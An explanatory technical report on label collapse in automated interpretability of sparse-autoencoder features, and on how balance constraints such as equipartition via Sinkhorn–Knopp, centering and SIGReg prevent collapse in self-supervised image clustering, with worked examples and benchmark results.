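# Label collapse in automated interpretability, and the balance constraints that prevent collapse in clustering

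## How features get labels, and what collapse means

Automated interpretability uses one AI model to describe, in plain words, what the internal parts of another model respond to. A large language model has too many parts for people to inspect by hand, so a second model reads text examples that activate a given part and writes a short label for it, such as "plural nouns" or "legal terminology". Many parts can end up with the same label, sometimes because they do the same thing and sometimes because the label is too vague to tell them apart.

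A similar problem has long been known in clustering, which sorts data into groups without human-supplied answers. A system that learns its own groups can end up putting everything into one of them. Researchers call this collapse, and a standard remedy forces the groups to be equal in size. Label collapse is the suspected counterpart in interpretability. Whether it is the same kind of failure, and whether the same remedy would suit it, depends on how features get their labels.

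### Neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers at each layer. A neuron is one position in such a list. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as firing when its value rises above zero. Most neurons don't stand for one recognisable thing, though researchers initially hoped they would. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. The commonly suspected cause is superposition, in which a network seems to store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

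If so, the natural unit is the combination, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding it. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. For an activity vector x, the sum is

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here each dᵢ is a fixed direction in the space of neuron values, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant offset. The SAE computes fᵢ(x) by taking a weighted sum of the neuron values and replacing any negative result with zero. The training loss penalises both the error in rebuilding x and the total of the fᵢ. The second penalty keeps most of the fᵢ at zero for any given token.

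Each direction, together with its strength, is a feature. This report also calls a neuron a feature when the neuron is what gets labeled. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. One team member then rated the interpretability of neurons and features without knowing which was which, and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for samples from features.

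Some features are easy to name. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". The first is about mathematics and the second about misspelling. But a typical SAE now has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and all of them start out unnamed.

### From activations to a label

The practice of having a language model write the labels dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to write and score a label for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or better, and OpenAI said that the vast majority scored poorly. Leo Gao, a member of the team, had already noticed that the labels tended to be too broad.

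Later pipelines follow the same outline. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) shows the steps well.

1. Collect. The researchers run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires.
2. Explain. For each feature, a language model called the explainer reads 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and writes down what they have in common.
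3. Score. Another model or procedure, the scorer, receives the label and a fresh mix of snippets, and has to work out which ones the feature fires on.

One of their features fired on phrases such as "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer described it as responding to prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. The scorer then had to use that description to separate more snippets like these from unrelated ones, such as text about frozen pizzas. Labeling a million features this way costs about $200.

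The scorer's input varies between pipelines. On Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, a stored run for a GPT-2 feature consists of twenty activating snippets and five others, each 17 tokens long with some tokens marked. For each snippet, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes these runs and finds that the level of such a score is weak evidence about the label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of text, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the phrasing of the label together shift scores more than the design of the SAE does. The scores can't be checked against true labels, because nobody knows the true label of a learned feature in advance.

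A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the open-source research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it covers every case where the feature fires but also many where it doesn't. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "stop" after "won't".

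Ordinary design choices can make labels too specific or too broad. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only the strongest examples writes short, specific labels that fail on weaker ones, while an explainer shown examples of all strengths can write labels too broad to mean much. They also prompt the explainer to be concise, which leaves little room for the detail that would distinguish a feature from its neighbours.

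Concept attribution, a related practice, credits parts of an input or of a model's internal activity to named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a form in which each concept gets a number for its contribution to the model's output, and a remainder covers what the concepts don't account for.

### When is a repeated label a failure?

Half the features in an SAE could carry the same label for three different reasons, which call for different responses.

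One kind of collapse is a degenerate solution, which is useless even though it achieves the best possible value of the objective. In *Self-Labelling via Simultaneous Clustering and Representation Learning*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) give an example from clustering, where a network has to sort images into groups while also inventing the groups. The loss for each image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's assigned group. If every image is assigned to group 7 and the network always predicts group 7 with certainty, every p equals 1 and the loss is 0, its lowest possible value. A better optimiser would not help, because this solution already minimises the loss. Asano and colleagues rule it out by requiring equal-sized groups, which makes the assignment an optimal transport problem.

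A labeling pipeline gives total collapse a bad score, at least when the test includes snippets that don't activate the feature. Suppose an explainer labels every feature "text". A scorer that applies this label correctly predicts that every snippet will activate the feature. It is right about all the activating snippets and wrong about all the others, so with equal numbers of each, it does no better than chance.

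Partial collapse is another matter. Bricken and colleagues looked closely at features for base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits. Their SAE with 512 features had a single one for it. With 4,096 features there were three:

- One fires mostly on letters inside base64 strings.
- Another fires mostly on single digits. It also makes the model expect something other than a digit next, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token.
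- The third looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it fires on strings which decode to ordinary ASCII text. Their clue was a token that stands for six spaces in a row.

The label "base64" is true of all three features. It would probably score well on each of them too, since randomly chosen counterexamples hardly ever contain base64, and EleutherAI concedes that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. But each feature also has a more specific true label. Label collapse occurs when a few labels cover a large part of the features even though more specific true labels exist. It could affect many features in the same SAE family. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of context.

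Unlike in the clustering case, the objective here does not favour the vague label, but only fails to penalise it. The scorer handles one feature at a time, so a label's score is the same whether or not two other features already have it. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, goes further and argues that selecting labels for high scores will tend to produce generic ones. A precise label should score at least as well as a vague one if the scorer can apply it, because it predicts the feature's firing more exactly. But few models could tell at a glance whether a piece of base64 decodes to readable text, and a scorer that cannot may well do better with the vaguer label, in which case the objective rewards vagueness rather than just failing to penalise it.

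Finally, a shared label may simply be correct. Information often passes through several layers of a network mostly unchanged, and SAEs trained separately on each layer will each find it. Anthropic's researchers, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, expect "lots of duplicate features across layers" in that case. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Lerner, Balcells and colleagues) compares features in adjacent layers and finds that a considerable number pass through from the previous layer. If a plural-noun feature in layer 5 reappears in layer 6, calling both "plural nouns" is accurate.

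Duplicates can also arise within one layer. Kim and colleagues describe "incoherent splitting", where two features divide the vocabulary of mathematics between them with no discernible principle. "Mathematics" is then about the best label for either feature, and any fault lies with the SAE. McCann allows for such cases and uses the terms "benign" and "pernicious" collision, but leaves telling them apart to later work. That would require going back to the features to check whether a sharper label was available, because a count of repeated labels doesn't show this.

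### Measuring repetition in bits

The count is still useful, and information theory provides a good one. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty as the average number of yes-or-no questions, or bits, needed to identify an outcome when the questions are chosen efficiently. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. For N equally likely outcomes, this equals log₂ N, so a random choice among 8 features has 3 bits of uncertainty.

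Now someone reads out the feature's label. If n features carry that label, the uncertainty falls to log₂ n. A random feature has probability n/N of carrying it, so the average uncertainty that remains is the sum of (n/N) log₂ n over all the labels. Subtracting this from the starting uncertainty gives the label information:

label information = log₂ N − Σ (n/N) log₂ n

This is the mutual information between feature and label, the number of bits of information that one gives about the other. McCann calls the same formula "descriptive resolution". The mutual information is highest, at log₂ N, when every feature has its own label, and is 0 when all features share one. With k different labels, it is at most log₂ k.

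For 8 features the sums are short:

| How the labels fall | Uncertainty left | Label information |
|---|---|---|
| One label for all 8 | log₂ 8 = 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Four labels, used 5, 1, 1 and 1 times | (5/8) log₂ 5 ≈ 1.45 bits | about 1.55 bits |
| Four labels, used twice each | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Eight labels, used once each | 0 bits | 3 bits |

The two middle rows have the same number of labels, but the even one carries more information. In general, when each item has exactly one label, the mutual information equals the entropy of the label frequencies, which is highest when all the frequencies are equal. Asano and colleagues apply this to images, using equal-sized groups to maximise the information between an image's group and its index in the dataset. This is label information with images in place of features, so the same measure can describe both kinds of collapse.

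Label information does not measure whether labels are true. In the second row, suppose that five features all fire on plural nouns in the same way, the other three fire on Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, and all eight are labeled correctly. Reaching the third row with the same four labels means relabeling three of the plural-noun features as "Hebrew", "DNA" and "base64". This raises label information from 1.55 to 2 bits but makes three labels false. Splitting a shared "base64" label into "base64 letters", "base64 digits" and "base64 that encodes text" would also raise label information, with every label true and more useful than before. Rewording some of the "plural nouns" labels as "nouns in the plural" would raise it too, because the two count as different labels, though a reader learns nothing extra.

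Does automated labeling collapse, so that a few labels cover much of a network even though more specific labels that are also true were available? And would forcing labels to be used evenly, as balance constraints do with clusters, produce better labels or false ones?

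## Self-labeling images with equal-sized clusters

Researchers introduced balance constraints to image clustering while trying to train image networks without human labels. Normally a network learns from photographs that people have sorted, such as ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. While learning to predict the category, the network also learns to turn each image into a representation, a list of numbers useful for other tasks such as finding objects. Sorting photographs by hand is slow, so researchers tried having the network sort them and then training it on the resulting categories.

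Self-labeling is less circular than it sounds, because even an untrained network picks up something about images. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) point out that a small classifier on top of AlexNet, an early image network, reaches 12% accuracy on ImageNet when AlexNet's own weights are random, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Their method, DeepCluster, tries to build on this weak signal.

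### How DeepCluster avoided collapse

DeepCluster alternates between two steps, for 500 passes over the images:

1. Cluster. The network computes a representation of every image, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the representations into k clusters. It places k centres so that the average squared distance from each representation to its nearest centre is as small as possible.
2. Train. The network goes through randomly cropped and flipped versions of the images and learns to predict each image's cluster number.

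The best results came from 10,000 clusters, ten times the number of human categories.

The training step has the degenerate solution described earlier, in which every image is in one cluster and the loss is zero. The clustering step also has a degenerate solution, because if the network gives every image the same representation, k-means can put its centres on that point and get an error of zero.

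An algorithm that optimised the representations and cluster labels together could go straight to this collapsed solution. Asano and colleagues explain that DeepCluster doesn't because it alternates between two steps. During the clustering step, the representations stay fixed, so k-means can't pull them together, and its centres spread out to cover them. During the training step, the cluster labels stay fixed, and the network has to push the clusters apart to predict the labels.

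DeepCluster also has two safeguards. When a cluster becomes empty, the algorithm picks another cluster at random, adds a slightly shifted copy of its centre, and divides its images between the two centres. The second safeguard deals with clusters of very unequal sizes. If 990 of 1,000 images are in cluster A and 10 are in cluster B, a network can get an average loss of only 0.06 by giving A a probability of 99% for every image. DeepCluster therefore samples the training images so that every cluster comes up equally often. A network that ignores the image can then do no better than giving each cluster a probability of 50%, which raises its average loss to 0.69, so using the image can reduce the loss by much more.

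A follow-up, *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data* (2019), calls these safeguards workarounds and says the alternating scheme is prone to trivial solutions. Asano and colleagues object that the two steps don't optimize a single shared quantity, which makes it hard to predict where the process will end up. *DDCL* (2026) raises the related objection that k-means sits outside the computations that carry the training signal to the network, so the clustering error can't train the network directly.

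### From equal sizes to optimal transport

SeLa, the method of Asano and colleagues, uses one loss for both steps. For N images and K clusters, it is

E = −(1/N) Σ q(y|i) log p(y|i)

where the sum runs over every image i and every cluster y. Here p(y|i) is the network's probability that image i belongs in cluster y, and q(y|i) is 1 if the image is currently in that cluster and 0 if not. Training changes p and leaves q alone, while reassignment changes q and leaves p alone. To rule out the degenerate solution, SeLa requires equipartition: every cluster must hold exactly N/K images.

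Four images and two clusters are enough to show the effect. The loss for assigning an image to a cluster is −ln p, where p is the model's predicted probability that the image belongs to that cluster.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cluster 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Cost in cluster 1 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Cost in cluster 2 | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
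| Extra cost of moving to cluster 2 | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

Cluster 1 is the most likely choice for all four images, and assigning them all to it gives a total loss of 1.20. Equipartition allows only two images per cluster, so two must move. Moving images 3 and 4 increases the loss least, to 2.45.

The balanced assignment fits the network's current predictions less well, but it gives the network something to learn. A network that gives the same answer for every image can now do no better than assigning 50% probability to each cluster, for a total loss of 4 × 0.693 = 2.77. To reduce the loss to zero, it has to tell images 1 and 2 apart from images 3 and 4.

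With four images the answer is easy to find by hand. For ImageNet, Asano and colleagues rewrite the problem. Let Q be a table with one row per cluster and one column per image, where each entry is q(y|i)/N, and let P hold p(y|i)/N in the same way. The task is then to

minimise Σ Q_yi · (−log P_yi), where every column of Q adds up to 1/N and every row to 1/K.

The sum equals E plus the constant log N, so the same Q minimizes both. Finding it is an optimal transport problem. Each image sends out 1/N of the total mass, each cluster receives 1/K, and moving a unit of mass from image i to cluster y adds −log P_yi to the sum. The fixed row and column totals are called the marginals. The cluster totals don't have to be equal, and *Labelling unlabelled videos from scratch with multi-modal self-supervision* (Asano, Patrick and colleagues, 2020) later adapted the method to clusters of unequal sizes.

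In this form, an image can be split between clusters, but there is always a best solution that puts each image in a single cluster. In the example, moving half of image 2 in place of half of image 3 would give a worse solution. Allowing fractions makes the problem a linear program, which can be solved exactly. But for 1.3 million images and 3,000 clusters, the table has close to 4 billion entries, and the usual methods work poorly at that size.

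### Solving it by rescaling rows and columns

SeLa settles for an approximate solution. It adds a term to the cost:

minimise Σ Q_yi · (−log P_yi) + (1/λ) · KL(Q ‖ rcᵀ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The vectors r and c hold the row and column totals, and rcᵀ is the table that spreads every image evenly over all the clusters. The new term pulls Q towards this even spread. A large λ makes the pull weak and keeps the solution close to that of the original problem.

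The benefit is that the solution now has a simple form. At the minimum, the slope of the cost with respect to each entry must equal a number that depends only on the row plus a number that depends only on the column. These numbers, a and b, come from the fixed totals:

−log P_yi + (1/λ)(log Q_yi + constant) = a_y + b_i

Solving for log Q_yi and taking exponentials gives Q_yi = α_y · (P_yi)^λ · β_i, or for the whole table

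Q = diag(α) P^λ diag(β)

where P^λ raises each entry to the power λ separately. So the solver only has to find one multiplier α_y for each row and one multiplier β_i for each column. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm finds them by taking turns. It chooses the row multipliers that give every row the right total, which spoils the column totals. Then it chooses the column multipliers that repair the columns, which spoils the rows a little, and so on:

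α_y ← (1/K) / Σ_i (P_yi)^λ β_i

β_i ← (1/N) / Σ_y α_y (P_yi)^λ

With four images, it is easier to count in whole images, so each column should add up to 1 and each row to 2. With λ = 1, the starting table is the network's probabilities. Cluster 1 adds up to 3 and cluster 2 to 1, so the algorithm multiplies the first row by 2/3 and the second by 2. Image 1 now has 0.60 in cluster 1 and 0.20 in cluster 2, which add up to 0.80, while image 4 has 0.40 and 0.80, which add up to 1.20. The algorithm then divides each column by its total so that it adds up to 1 again. The table below shows how the amount of each image in cluster 1 changes.

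| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Total in cluster 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Rows rescaled | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Columns rescaled | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 2.09 |
| After a second round | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 2.01 |
| After a third round | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 2.00 |

Images 1 and 2 end up mostly in cluster 1, and images 3 and 4 mostly in cluster 2. Assigning each image to the cluster that holds more of it gives the exact balanced solution. But λ = 1 leaves the assignment quite soft, with only 55% of image 2 in cluster 1. SeLa uses λ = 25, which would put 99.9% of image 2 in cluster 1 and the same share of image 3 in cluster 2. The rescaling would then take hundreds of rounds to converge in this small example. On ImageNet, Asano and colleagues report that the algorithm converges within two minutes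 on a graphics processor. The work in each round grows only in proportion to the number of images times the number of clusters.

### What the constraint has to do with information

Asano and colleagues have a short argument for why their objective maximises the mutual information between an image's cluster and its index. For a given assignment Q, the loss is lowest when the network's table P matches Q exactly. At that point the loss (with log N added) equals the joint entropy of cluster and index, H(y, i), which can be rewritten as

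H(y) + H(i) − I(y, i)

where I is the mutual information. H(i) is always log N, because every image counts equally, and equipartition fixes H(y) at log K. With both of these constant, a lower loss means higher mutual information.

One can instead drop the equal-size constraint and maximise I(y, i) = H(y) − H(y|i), where H(y|i) is the uncertainty about the cluster once the image is known. The solution still has equal-sized clusters.

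However, mutual information doesn't distinguish sensible clusters from arbitrary ones. There are three ways to divide the four images into two pairs, and each carries exactly 1 bit. Images 1 and 2 are paired only because of the network's probabilities, which reflect its architecture, its earlier training, and the random cropping and distortion of the images. The cropping and distortion train the network to give the same answer for different views of the same photograph.

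In one of SeLa's experiments, a network trained on its initial random assignment without ever updating it. A linear classifier on AlexNet's fourth layer then reached 18.3% accuracy on ImageNet, about what an untrained network gives. With 80 reassignments during training, it reached 44.7%. Balance alone therefore contributed very little, since a random assignment to 3,000 clusters is already close to balanced and carries nearly the maximum information.

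### What SeLa achieved

Researchers usually test a method like this with a linear probe. They freeze the trained network, train a linear classifier on its representations using human labels, and report the classifier's accuracy. In 2019, SeLa's best layer reached 47.1% with AlexNet on ImageNet, compared with 41.0% for DeepCluster and 54.4% for a network trained entirely with human labels.

The number of clusters made only a modest difference. AlexNet scored 42.1% with 1,000 clusters, 44.7% with 3,000 and 43.8% with 10,000. Photographs can be grouped in several ways, such as by colour, object or viewpoint, so SeLa can also learn ten clusterings at once on top of one shared network. This raised AlexNet from 44.7% to 46.7%, and ResNet-50, a larger network, from 51.8% to 61.5%. ResNet-50 trained on human labels scored 76.3%.

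The clusters are also useful without the network that produced them. Asano and colleagues trained a new AlexNet from scratch using the finished cluster numbers as labels, and it reached 46.5%, almost the same as the original. They conclude that the quality of the representation depends on the final assignment, not on learning the representation and the assignment together.

Most clusters did not match human categories closely. At the start of training, the images in a typical cluster were about as mixed as if they came from 400 equally common ImageNet categories. By the end, the average had fallen to 66, though a few clusters contained images almost entirely from one category. This is acceptable for SeLa, which uses the clusters only to learn a good representation, but labels meant for people to read have to meet a higher standard.

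The comparison with DeepCluster doesn't isolate the effect of equal sizes, since the two methods differ in other ways. Asano and colleagues ran a more direct test on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training images in each of ten categories. They replaced Sinkhorn–Knopp with k-means and left the rest of their method unchanged. Linear-probe accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.5%, so the equal-size constraint helped modestly on this evenly divided dataset.

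### Balancing one batch at a time

SeLa has to go through the whole dataset before it can reassign the images, which is impractical for billions of images. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduced SwAV, which solves this by balancing each batch of training images separately.

SwAV keeps a set of vectors called prototypes, one per cluster, and trains them along with the network. It makes two different crops of each image in a batch. It compares each crop's representation with all the prototypes, then runs three rounds of Sinkhorn–Knopp to spread the batch equally over the prototypes. The paper calls each crop's balanced assignment a code. The network learns to predict each crop's code from the other crop of the same image. Balancing about 4,000 representations over 3,000 prototypes takes 35 milliseconds.

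If a small batch has fewer images than there are prototypes, whole images cannot be divided equally among the prototypes. For batches of 256 images, SwAV stores the roughly 3,800 representations from the last 15 batches and balances them together with the new ones.

SwAV also keeps the fractions that Sinkhorn–Knopp produces, whereas SeLa rounds them to whole assignments. Rounding made the network converge quickly but to a worse solution. However, keeping fractions makes collapse possible again if the smoothing parameter ε, which plays the role of 1/λ in SeLa, is too high. With a high ε, Caron and colleagues found that all the images usually collapsed to the same representation, with each one spread evenly over all the prototypes. Every prototype then receives exactly its share, so the equal-size constraint is satisfied, but the code contains no information about the image. In the formula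 above, H(y) is at its maximum but H(y|i) is just as large, so the mutual information is zero. Equal totals therefore prevent collapse only if each item also has a fairly definite assignment.

In explaining why SwAV works, *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) adds the condition that the prototypes start out evenly spread in different directions, so that dividing a batch equally among them also spreads out the representations.

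SwAV reached 75.3% on ImageNet with ResNet-50, compared with SeLa's 61.5% a year earlier. Much of that gain came from newer training techniques rather than from balance. The SwAV paper rebuilt the older methods with the same techniques, including extra small crops of each image, and trained each for 400 passes over the data. SwAV scored 74.1%, the rebuilt SeLa 71.8%, and the rebuilt DeepCluster, which still used k-means, 74.3%. With longer training, DeepCluster reached 75.2%, about level with SwAV. So a balance constraint isn't necessary for good representations. SwAV's advantage over DeepCluster was that it could learn from a stream of images without repeated passes. *Converge to Surprise* (2026) likewise describes the change as replacing offline k-means with an online balanced assignment.

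### Preventing collapse without equal clusters

DINO, the next method from the same group, prevents collapse with much simpler operations. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, train one network, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher, on a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights, so they change more gradually. The two networks could easily satisfy this objective by giving the same output for every image.

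DINO applies two operations to the teacher's output:

- Centering subtracts a running average of the teacher's past scores from the current scores. If one output has been high for nearly every image, this brings it down.
- Sharpening exaggerates the differences between the scores before turning them into probabilities, so that the teacher commits to a few outputs.

Centering and sharpening each prevent the kind of collapse that the other would cause. When Caron and colleagues removed centering, the teacher put all its probability on the same output for every image, and the entropy of its output fell to 0. When they removed sharpening, the teacher spread its probability evenly over all K outputs, and the entropy rose to log K. SwAV collapsed in this second way when ε was high.

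Replacing centering with Sinkhorn–Knopp in DINO made little difference when the slowly moving teacher was in place, with accuracy of 76.0% compared with 76.1% for centering. Without the slow teacher, DINO with centering dropped to 0.1%, which is chance. SwAV, which has no slow teacher and relies on Sinkhorn–Knopp, reached 71.8% in the same comparison. Whether a system needs a balance constraint thus depends on what else in it prevents collapse.

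Centering and balancing are closely related. *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods* (2024) shows that probability centering, a variant of centering, is equivalent to one round of Sinkhorn–Knopp, except that it uses a moving average where Sinkhorn–Knopp uses the current batch.

Another family of methods has no clusters and instead constrains the numbers in the representation. Uelwer, Robine and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, call these information maximisation methods. One of them, VICReg, has a variance penalty, which applies when one of the numbers hardly varies from image to image. This rules out a constant representation. But all the numbers could still vary in unison, and would then carry no more information than one number. VICReg therefore also has a covariance penalty, which discourages the numbers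 from rising and falling together. Barlow Twins, a related method, does something similar with the correlations between two views of each image.

### What recent systems use

Some of the largest image models still use Sinkhorn–Knopp. DINO's successor, *DINOv2* (2023), replaced centering with three rounds of it. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, does the same in both of its main losses, one for whole images and one for small patches. The whole-image loss has about 256,000 prototypes, but a training batch has only 4,096 images. Each prototype's equal share is therefore a small fraction of one image, so the constraint can only work with soft assignments.

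DINOv2 and DINOv3 also use a penalty called KoLeo, which is the average of −log of the distance from each representation to its nearest neighbour in the batch. It becomes very large when two representations nearly coincide. DINOv3 also uses Gram anchoring, but for a different problem, the gradual loss of detail in patch representations during long training runs. To balance DINOv3's training data, Siméoni and colleagues grouped about 17 billion Instagram images into clusters and sampled evenly across them to get 1.7 billion training images. This should make equal-sized clusters a more natural fit for the data.

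The same combination was still in use in October 2026. *Learning the Shared Latent Structure of Cryo-EM Inverse Problems* (2026) applies it to microscope images of molecules. It uses Sinkhorn–Knopp to balance the teacher's outputs, and also uses KoLeo and Gram anchoring.

Balestriero and LeCun (2025) regard the usual protections against collapse as a patchwork of heuristics. Their method, *LeJEPA*, trains a network to give similar representations to different views of an image, and adds one penalty, SIGReg, on the distribution of representations in a batch. The method has no teacher, prototypes or clusters. SIGReg pushes the distribution towards an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud of points with the same spread in every direction. It picks random directions, measures where the points fall along each one, and penalises any departure from a standard bell curve. If all the representations were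 identical, they would form a single spike along every direction and the penalty would be large.

Balestriero and LeCun chose this target because nobody knows in advance what the representations will be used for. If the representations vary little in some direction, they will work less well for later tasks that depend on that direction. Balestriero and LeCun prove that spreading the representations equally in all directions minimises the worst-case error. LeJEPA reaches 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe, using the large image network ViT-H/14.

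SIGReg is weaker in practice than in theory. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 representations with 64 dimensions each. They confined each batch to a lower-dimensional subspace, then adjusted the representations to minimize SIGReg. Used as a statistical test, SIGReg accepted every batch that filled only 48 of the 64 dimensions, and 90% of those that filled only 32.

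In a batch of 256 points, sampling noise makes it hard to tell a cloud that fills only 48 of 64 dimensions from a perfectly round one. The flattened cloud's measured spread differs between random directions with a variance of about 0.010, but sampling noise alone gives estimates of a round cloud's spread a variance of about 0.008. Testing more directions doesn't help, but larger batches do, and with 1,024 points SIGReg rejected the flattened clouds.

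Das and Chaudhari also argue that a round Gaussian is the wrong target, because it makes the length of a representation independent of its direction. The other half of LeJEPA's objective pulls together different views of an image. This favours short representations for ambiguous images, whose views tend to disagree. The representations of these images lie in particular directions, typically between two categories, so length and direction ought to be related.

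On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories, SIGReg gave 78.9% accuracy. A stricter penalty that enforced all the properties of the round cloud gave 80.0%. Keeping only the separate constraints on length and direction, without requiring the two to be independent, raised accuracy to 81.0%.

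## What equal-sized clusters do to uneven data

Most of the results in the previous section come from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where every category has about the same number of images. Few real collections are that even. iNaturalist 2018 has roughly 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species of plants and animals, and some species have far more photographs than others because they are more abundant or easier to photograph. A method that divides these photographs into groups of equal size can't produce one group per species.

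Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, study how favoring equal-sized clusters affects the representations a network learns from uneven data. They argue that even methods with no explicit clusters have a uniform prior, an assumption made before seeing any data that favors clusters of about equal size.

### Why preventing collapse favours equal groups

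The argument relates four methods to k-means, the clustering algorithm in DeepCluster.

- SwAV is the simplest case. It requires equal totals, so it amounts to k-means with fixed cluster sizes.
- MSN (Masked Siamese Networks) trains a network to put a partly masked view of an image in the same cluster as another view of it. To prevent collapse, the loss also rewards a high entropy of the average assignment over the batch, and so an equal use of all clusters.
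- VICReg has no clusters, but part of its loss has the same form as the k-means error.
- SimCLR pulls two views of an image together and pushes them away from the other images in the batch. Its loss is equivalent to VICReg's under certain conditions, and the argument then carries over.

The VICReg case depends on an identity. For a cluster of n points with centre μ,

Σ ‖x − μ‖² = (1/2n) Σ ‖x − x′‖²

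where the right-hand sum runs over all ordered pairs of points in the cluster. An objective can therefore do the work of k-means without computing any centres, by pulling the members of each group together. VICReg pulls together the views of each image, while its variance and covariance penalties keep the groups apart. The proof uses a simplified version of the loss and assumes that the pull has much more weight than the penalties. Each group in it also consists of views of a single image, so the link to equal-sized classes is less direct than for SwAV and MSN. The case for VICReg and SimCLR rests more on experiments.

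K-means does not constrain cluster sizes, but it works best when clusters are round and contain similar numbers of points. Suppose 990 points of one class are spread evenly between 0 and 10 on a line, and 10 points of another class all lie at 16. Separating the classes gives a total squared error of about 8,250. Cutting the large class in half and adding the small class to the nearer half gives only about 2,770, and k-means minimizes this error, so it favors the cut. Increasing only the size of the second class to 990 points would raise the error of the same cut to about 25,900, and k-means would keep the classes apart.

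MSN's entropy term has a similar effect on what the network learns to represent. Suppose half the photographs in a collection were taken outdoors and a tenth show a bird. Dividing them into outdoor and indoor gives an entropy of 1 bit, while dividing them by whether they show a bird gives 0.47 bits. The loss favours the first division, even if a later user needs to recognise birds. SeLa justified equal clusters as a way to maximise information, and Assran and colleagues draw the same conclusion about maximising information in general. The concepts people care about are often unevenly distributed, so they don't have the highest entropy.

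### The same images in different batches

To test this, Assran and colleagues changed only how they grouped ImageNet's images into batches. In the balanced condition, each batch contained equal numbers of images from 960 of the 1,000 classes. In the other condition, a batch of the same size came from 8 classes for SimCLR, or 2 for MSN and VICReg. (The appendix on training settings lists 100 and 10 classes for MSN, but the main text and the results give 960 and 2.) In both conditions, every image was equally likely to be selected at each step, so the networks trained on the same data overall.

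They also trained two methods that don't compute statistics over a batch. MAE hides parts of an image and reconstructs the missing pixels. The other, data2vec, learns by matching representations, much as MSN does, but avoids collapse through its architecture and careful settings. A linear probe on ImageNet then gave these accuracies:

| Method | 960 classes per batch | 2 or 8 classes per batch |
|---|---|---|
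| SimCLR | 66.9% | 55.8% |
| MSN | 77.1% | 59.4% |
| VICReg | 69.1% | 51.4% |
| data2vec | 41.5% | 40.6% |
| MAE | 65.9% | 65.8% |

SimCLR lost about 11 points and MSN and VICReg lost 17.7 each, while data2vec and MAE lost less than one point. When the probe was trained on only 1% of the human labels, MSN lost 38.2 points and VICReg lost 30.5.

Training on uneven batches mostly hurt the models' ability to recognize categories. On iNaturalist, SimCLR lost 8.0 points, MSN 15.1 and VICReg 17.3, but on two tests of judging distance, none of the three changed by more than 2 points. Assran and colleagues also generated pictures from MSN's prototypes. After training on balanced batches, many prototypes corresponded to particular ImageNet classes, while after training on uneven batches they corresponded more to shape, pose or texture.

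A likely reason is that the differences between two classes aren't enough to spread the images evenly over the clusters. MSN had 1,024 prototypes, and an even spread over them has 10 bits of entropy. Two equally common classes account for only 1 bit, so the other 9 have to come from other differences between the images.

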